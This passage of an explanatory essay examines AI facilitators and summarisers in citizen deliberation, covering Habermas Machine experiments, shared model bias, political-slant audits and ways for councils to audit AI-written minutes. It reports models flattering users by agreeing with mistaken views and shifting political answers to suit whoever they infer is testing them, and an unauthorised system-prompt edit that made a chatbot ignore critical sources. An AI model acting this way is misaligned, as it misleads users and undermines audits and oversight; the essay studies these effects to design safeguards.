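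*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the simulated votes are only guesses. Participants vote on the finalists but never see the candidates the system rejected on their behalf. If the second model predicts some people's preferences badly, perhaps because they write in an unusual way, the system could eliminate the statement they would have liked best.

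### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training in writing group statements and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time.

The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. Separate raters found them clearer and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

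A preference of 56 to 44 over amateurs is modest, and a professional mediator might well have won. This experiment also left out the critiques, so the human mediators had no chance to revise their statements, and nobody knows how much critiques would have helped them.

Opinions also moved closer together. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, rose by about eight points on average after people used the machine. A three-to-two split scores 20 on this measure. In the first of three samples, the share of groups entirely on one side rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. But opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the cause may be working towards a shared statement, whoever writes it.

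### Minorities and the critique round

Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine favoured the majority by using software to place every opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. They calculated the weight of the minority's opinions in each group statement. If the majority's opinions average 100 on this line and the minority's average 0, a minority weight of 0.29 puts the statement at 71, and a weight of 0.36 puts it at 64.

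Those were the actual average weights before and after the critiques. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, so the first statements weighted them in proportion to their numbers and the revised statements gave them more weight. Participants preferred the revised statements about two thirds of the time. To check that participants were not just favouring whichever statement came last, the researchers had 50 more groups compare revised statements that used their critiques with others that ignored them. The groups preferred those that used the critiques.

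Statements could leave out the minority's reasons even with a minority weight of 0.36, because the line measures only the degree of a text's agreement or disagreement. A vague statement in the middle could score as well as one that includes a specific objection. The resident who would accept a sports court only if it were well away from the lime trees cares more about that condition than about where the statement falls on the line.

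A critique round gives her a good chance to restore her condition. She can write her objection privately, without interrupting a meeting or contradicting a facilitator in front of others, and the evidence suggests the system will use it. But participants see only the group statement, not each other's original opinions, so she can't tell if someone else's condition is missing. Organisers could fix this by showing everyone the original opinions next to the draft.

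The statements gave the minority extra weight, but people's own opinions tended to shift toward the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A group statement can therefore give more weight to a minority view while some of the people who held it are changing sides.

In an online citizens' assembly with 200 people, opinions in different groups sometimes moved in the same direction. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%. Better arguments could have this effect, but so could bias in the machine's statements. The researchers found a weak tendency for opinions to move more when the statements leaned to one side, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), which does not rule out a small bias. A stronger test would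 have other groups discuss the same questions without the machine.

### Does aiming at agreement defeat the purpose?

Some critics object to the machine's goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises several of their arguments. Volpe argues that Habermas never meant deliberation to be organised around producing consensus, and that doing so may conflict with people's freedom to reason together on their own terms. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, voting method and target already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also argue that such systems take the politics out of political disagreement. A statement could win approval because it avoids the conflict that people needed to discuss.

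A related objection is that people lose something by not talking to each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post about the Habermas Machine, says AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never met or exchanged messages. The machine's designers accept that participants therefore lose body language and the chance to build relationships, but point out that people who give their opinions privately also face less social pressure.

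On consensus, they reply that a group statement does not have to express a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they disagree. In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say that common ground can take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". They add that the statements are proposals for people to criticise or reject, and that AI should not manipulate people into agreeing.

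This shows that the machine need not hide disagreement, but it may still tend to. It selects statements by predicted approval, so one that describes a dispute will win only if people are likely to rank it above one that avoids the dispute. In the French park, residents on both sides might have approved of "the park should be welcoming and safe", which says nothing about whether to close it at night. The later paper acknowledges that aiming for endorsement in very large groups could produce short, bland statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* notes that developers could instruct the machine to highlight disagreement instead. They would probably also have to change how it selects statements, for example by rewarding those in which each side recognises its own position.

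Zaghouani proposes letting participants challenge individual clauses and see which contributions each clause came from. The system would check a source by removing one person's contribution, generating the text again and seeing whether the clause changed. This could help the resident find out whether her remark affected the statement. Nobody has yet tested this design with a real group, and removing any one person's contribution might not change a clause that several people inspired.

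### Why the human and AI figures can't be ranked

Studies of human and AI facilitators have measured different things, so their figures don't show whether AI facilitators influence groups less. At Yale, moderators who argued against the more popular option reduced its support by about 20 percentage points. In São Tomé, the leader's identity explained about a fifth of the variance in a typical answer. The largest shift that Parisi and colleagues report for AI facilitators is 5.5 points.

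The Yale figure is a share of voters choosing between two options, while the charity figure is a share of a budget. An average budget shift of 5.5 points could mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in ten moved 55 points. The Yale moderators were also told to take sides, whereas the AI facilitators were supposed to be neutral. A model told to argue for one charity might have had a much larger effect.

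The São Tomé figure measures how much leaders differed rather than a shift, so it would be zero if a single AI facilitator pushed every group equally towards one charity. The leaders in São Tomé also recorded the group's answer, while participants in the charity experiment each entered their own. An AI facilitator that also writes the record has more opportunities to change the result.

The city experiment comes closest to a fair comparison, because the human and AI facilitators had the same task and core instructions. The best city won in 30% of groups with a human facilitator and 23% of groups with an AI one. With 70 groups of each kind, the true difference could plausibly be from 22 points in favour of the human facilitators to 8 points in favour of the AI. That range includes an effect as large as the one at Yale. To reliably detect a difference between 30% and 20%, researchers would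 need about 290 groups of each kind, roughly four times as many as this experiment had.

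## Where the comparison with human facilitators fails

Suppose 100 towns each hold a forum on whether to use a piece of land for gardens or a sports court, and a ministry averages the recorded support for gardens. Each town has its own human facilitator, who shifts the recorded figure up or down, typically by 10 percentage points. Because the facilitators' biases are independent, most of these errors cancel out, and the national average is off by only about 1 point. Now suppose every town uses the same AI summariser, which always adds 3 points to the support for gardens. It distorts each town's result much less than a typical facilitator does, but the national average is off by 3 points, and including more towns would not reduce that error.

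If facilitators share a bias c, and their individual biases around it have a standard deviation of σ, then for the average over n forums

expected squared error = c² + σ²/n

More forums shrink only the second term. The typical error is the square root of the total.

| Number of forums | Human facilitators (c = 0, σ = 10) | One model (c = 3, σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 3 points |
| 11 | 3 points | 3 points |
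| 100 | 1 point | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3 points | 3 points |

With these invented numbers, a town planning one park should prefer the model and the ministry should prefer the people.

The difference also matters if nobody calculates a national average. Suppose the towns' true support for gardens is spread evenly between 40% and 60%, and each town builds whatever has a recorded majority. The model wrongly gives gardens to the 15 towns where support is between 47% and 50%, so the country ends up with 65 gardens. The human facilitators get about 32 towns wrong, about twice as many, but roughly half of those towns wrongly get a garden and half wrongly go without, so the country ends up with about 50.

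Real facilitators share biases too, because they learn from the same manuals and often work for the same employer. In Kampala, groups facilitated by city officials were more likely to choose higher fees than groups facilitated by outsiders. If the 100 human facilitators shared a bias of 2 points, their average would be off by about 2.2 points instead of 1.

### What the São Tomé method would miss

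The São Tomé method can't detect a bias that all the leaders share. If the same model led every group and added 3 points each time, the leaders' share of the variance would be zero, just as it would be if the model had no influence.

Other comparisons could reveal the bias, though each has a gap.

| Comparison | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with no facilitator | A shift in one direction in the model's groups | Which of the model's actions caused the shift |
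| Groups with other models | Leanings that differ between models | Leanings that all the models share |
| Members' private opinions before and after | A record that differs from what members think, or a change in what they think | Whether the model or the discussion itself changed their minds |

If recorded support typically varies by 15 points from group to group, the first comparison, which the charity experiment used, would need about 390 groups with the model and 390 without it to detect a 3-point shift reliably. Comparing each record with a private ballot of the same residents removes most of that variation. If the gap between record and ballot varies by only 5 points, about 25 groups would be enough. Some of that gap could be honest compromise, so researchers should test a human minute-taker's records in the same way.

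### Political leanings in general tests

Researchers have measured political slant more than most other biases that models acquire in training. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, three sets of political questions. Every model's answers were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans on 57% to 63% of the 1,540 questions from American opinion surveys, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) also reports a left-leaning slant in every model it covers, with little variation between them. These results suggest that the models share much of their political bias.

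But Törnberg and Schimmel then changed one sentence, which told the model who was asking. They ran this test on the 500 most partisan survey questions.

| Who is asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When nobody was named, the models still tended to report that the person asking wanted the answer Democrats prefer. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual tests partly measure how a model adapts to the person it infers is testing it. They also note that the most left-leaning models moved furthest right for the conservative asker. This is weaker support than it looks, because they tested only six models and those that started further left had more room to move.

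If a summariser adapts to residents in the same way, its slant would differ between a conservative town and a progressive one, and some of the bias would cancel out over many forums. But it might adapt to the organiser instead. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that ten models also changed their stance depending on a question's terminology and premises. A ministry that sends every town the same remit and model instruction could therefore cause the same shift everywhere. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models leaned left most strongly in English, so translating a transcript before summarising it might also change the slant.

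A model can also be biased without taking a position. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matching requests about opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and had another model judge whether the two answers used similar framing. Out of a perfect 100%, GPT-5.5 scored 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro about 41% and Grok 4.1 Fast 47%. The score doesn't show which side a model favours, so two models with the same score could have opposite biases. In minutes, uneven framing might look like "the court was popular, though some people worried about noise" for one proposal and "some people worried about pests, though the garden was popular" for the other. Both could be accurate, and only a comparison of many records would show that gardens always got the more favourable ending.

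Some model leanings differ by developer. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked small models from seven developers, before and after post-training, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes. After post-training, six of the seven had moved toward the developer's own country or region. The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which went from roughly even odds of siding with China to about 18 to 1. Six out of seven could still be chance (p = 0.125), but the change in Qwen is too large to dismiss.

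Bladon and Bent found that most of the models were close to neutral before post-training, which seems to conflict with the common explanation that slant comes from the training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports roughly three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the datasets it covers. Both findings could be right, because a test of sympathy for countries is weak evidence of slant on taxes or welfare. A model may also have learned a leaning that a multiple-choice test doesn't detect until after post-training.

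### How similar different models' answers are

AI models' tendency to suggest the same few ideas might matter more to a design group than party-political bias. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then compared the lists. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

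Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the comparison with unrelated requests is too easy a test. This software will rate two essays about parks as similar even if one proposes a pond and the other a skate ramp. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% of the pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues treated as high. Answers in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

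Schaeffer and colleagues also found that answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, and that changing the prompt made answers more varied. They don't dispute that the river is common, since it appeared in about 80% of their own models' answers. They leave open whether the hivemind is real, partly because Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Wenger and Kenett, cited in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), did compare models with people on creative tasks, and found that models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did.

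Kim and colleagues studied mistakes, which can be checked against a correct answer. They tested 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate how much the models have in common. If three independent forecasters each give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three have a large error in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect anyway, for instance because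 some questions are hard for everyone.

### Training on human approval

Developers often improve a model by having people compare pairs of answers. They train a second model to predict which answer people prefer and give each new answer a score, called a reward. They then adjust the first model to produce answers with higher rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how this can turn raters' slight preference for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user who is wrong, into a strong tendency in the model.

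In the simplest case, all answers that agree with a mistaken user get one reward and all answers that correct the user get another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(βd), where d is the extra reward for agreeing and β is how strongly the developers optimise for reward. A model that agreed half of the time before training would agree 73% of the time afterwards if βd = 1, and 95% if βd = 3. If correcting the user got the higher reward, d would be negative and the same training would make the model less sycophantic.

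Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Agreement earned a higher average reward than correction on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, so training with these models pushes towards correction more often than not.

Adding raters doesn't necessarily help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, in which case checking that they agree won't remove it. The first formula applies to raters as well as to facilitators. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that raters also tend to prefer typical answers over equally correct unusual ones, but that some models give answers that are too varied.

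When residents disagree in a meeting, a summariser may be most likely to agree with whoever writes its instructions, usually the organiser. If a city asked for "a summary of residents' views on our plan for a greener square", the model might play down the views of residents who wanted parking. Officials may have had a similar effect in Kampala, where people could guess the answer the authority wanted.

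### Leanings in summaries

A model that leans left when asked for its own opinion may not lean left when it summarises someone else's. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used the AI tools in three web browsers to collect 41,331 summaries of American news articles. On average, the summaries were somewhat less slanted than the articles, although most summaries of slanted articles kept the slant. About 30% of left- or right-leaning articles got a more neutral summary, and 95% of neutral articles got a neutral one.

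But the tools did not tone down every kind of article equally.

| Browser | Articles favourable to Republicans that got a more neutral summary | Articles hostile to Republicans that got a more neutral summary | Angry articles that got a less angry summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | 53% | 24% | 73% |
| Google Chrome | 40% | 24% | 53% |
| Perplexity Comet | 31% | 20% | 42% |

There was no such gap for the Democrats, as the browsers toned down about a third of both favourable and hostile articles. The pattern for Republicans appeared in all three browsers, which suggests a shared bias, but Xia and colleagues caution that articles may express praise and criticism differently. For example, an admiring adjective is easier to leave out than a reported criminal charge.

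Other results on summaries show political leans in different directions. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) describes a test in which models summarised equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning articles. Every family of models produced skewed summaries, but Llama 3 leaned right, while Qwen2.5 leaned left in its smaller versions and centre-right in its largest. The Claude models in the study by Cunningham and colleagues covered left-of-centre politicians more fully. The uniform left lean in general tests is therefore a poor guide to which way a particular summariser will lean.

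The clearest effect shared by the three browsers was to make angry texts calmer. In a record of a planning meeting, this could help residents who put their case mildly and hurt the one who is furious about losing the lime trees. Human minute-takers often tone down anger too, because their guides tell them to keep the record measured. None of these researchers tested design discussions, where a model might favour greenery or compromise rather than a party.

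### Rank, stake and trust

An AI facilitator has no job title and won't live next to the park, so residents may find it easier to criticise the city in front of a program than in front of a city official. The Kampala case makes this plausible, but the experiments on AI facilitators mostly measured participation, agreement and decisions, not what people kept to themselves. Some residents may instead say less if they know the city bought the program and it is recording them.

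Having no status can also make a facilitator less useful. Participants in Alsobay and colleagues' study found the AI facilitator more distracting than the human ones, probably in part because its messages were much longer. Alsobay and colleagues also note that people may find reasons to dismiss criticism from an AI system. A group that is ignoring its quietest member may need a facilitator it can't easily dismiss.

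On the other hand, people may trust a program too much because it has nothing to gain. Phan and colleagues observe that people often see language models as neutral and authoritative. In Parisi and colleagues' charity experiment, participants trusted the process more under the same conditions in which the facilitators shifted allocations. Spada and Vreeland's advice to warn participants about the moderator's influence applies to programs too, and the warning should cover whoever wrote the program's instructions.

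### One instruction for every forum

A system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator of an AI product gives the model before any user writes to it. In February 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI added a line to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, instructing it to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A cofounder said the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). In May, xAI blamed another unauthorised change for Grok's answers about South Africa to unrelated questions (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). In July, users reported that Grok's answers had shifted to the political right, which an expert attributed to a new system prompt (Fortune, 2025).

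The operator of a summariser for councils could change the minutes of every meeting from the next morning by adding "emphasise points of agreement" to the prompt. A ministry that wanted the same from 100 human facilitators would have to ask each of them, and some would refuse or tell a journalist. But an operator can correct a fault everywhere at once, whereas retraining 100 people takes months and doesn't always work.

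Users caught the February change because xAI publishes Grok's prompts. Public bodies could also publish their summarisers' prompts and templates, and give the model version and date on each set of minutes. These steps would not expose a change in the model's training. Phan and colleagues used about 1,000 training prompts to raise one small model's score for even-handed framing from 21% to 62%. An operator could presumably use similar training to make a model less even-handed.

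### Rerunning a transcript

A model can process the same meeting transcript hundreds of times with one detail changed, so a council can run an experiment on a single meeting. This wouldn't work with a human minute-taker, who would remember the meeting from the first attempt.

Researchers in other fields already test models by changing selected details of the input and measuring how much the output changes. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) covers 18 models and 3,000 real call transcripts. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) describes a system that judges news stories through a debate between models. The researchers tested it by changing the speaking order and the names of the two sides and checking how far the scores moved. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tests models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care. The researchers changed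 patients' gender and first name but kept the medical details the same. They also measured how much the results varied between identical runs, since a model can give different answers even on its most predictable setting.

For a park meeting, a council could do this:

1. Summarise the original transcript 40 times and count how often the lime trees appear.
2. Give the resident who mentioned them a different name and summarise that version 40 times.
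3. Move the discussion of the trees to another part of the meeting and repeat.
4. Exchange "gardens" and "sports court" throughout and repeat.

If the trees appeared in 34 of the 40 original summaries and 22 of the 40 with the new name, the difference would be 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10. That would be good evidence that the name mattered.

The last step, exchanging the arguments and the number of supporters, is necessary because changing names and order can't detect a model that favours gardens whoever proposes them. If gardens get the warmer summary both before and after the exchange, the cause is the word "gardens".

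Some swaps produce nonsense, such as residents worrying about floodlights on the allotments. *EQUITRIAGE* left out cases such as pregnancy for the same reason. Moving one remark can also separate it from its replies, so moving a whole topic is safer.

The method works best for minutes written after the discussion. When the model facilitates live, a rerun can show what else it might have written, but not how the residents would have responded.

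### Using several models

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a theoretical result by Kleinberg and Raghavan. Decision-makers can each have good reason to choose the same scoring rule and still be worse off as a group, because the rule fails all of them in the same cases. The same could happen to councils that each buy the best summariser.

Using several models helps only to the extent that their biases differ. If k models have biases of typical size σ, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then the average of their biases has

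variance = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The average of three models with a typical bias of 3 points would be off by about 1.7 points if their biases were independent, and by 2.8 if the biases had a correlation of 0.8, which is hardly better than one model. Nobody knows the correlation for summaries of design meetings. Kim and colleagues found shared mistakes, which are a reason to expect a fairly high correlation, and Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not bring real diversity. The differences between developers and between browsers are more encouraging, and suggest choosing models from different companies, perhaps in different countries.

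A ministry could assign models to towns by lottery. Biases that differ between models would then partly cancel out across towns, though each town would still get the full bias of its own model. The São Tomé method would also work again, because there would be differences between models to detect.

A single town could instead have three models summarise the same transcript and ask a person to check every point where the summaries disagree. This is better than having a fourth model merge the summaries, since that model would add its own bias. If two summaries mention the lime trees and one does not, the person knows where to look in the recording, but nothing prompts a check if all three leave them out.

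A council with money for only one safeguard should probably not spend it on a second model. It could instead have a person write separate minutes for a random sample of meetings and compare them with the model's. People also make many mistakes, but they are less likely than a second model to make the same ones as the first.
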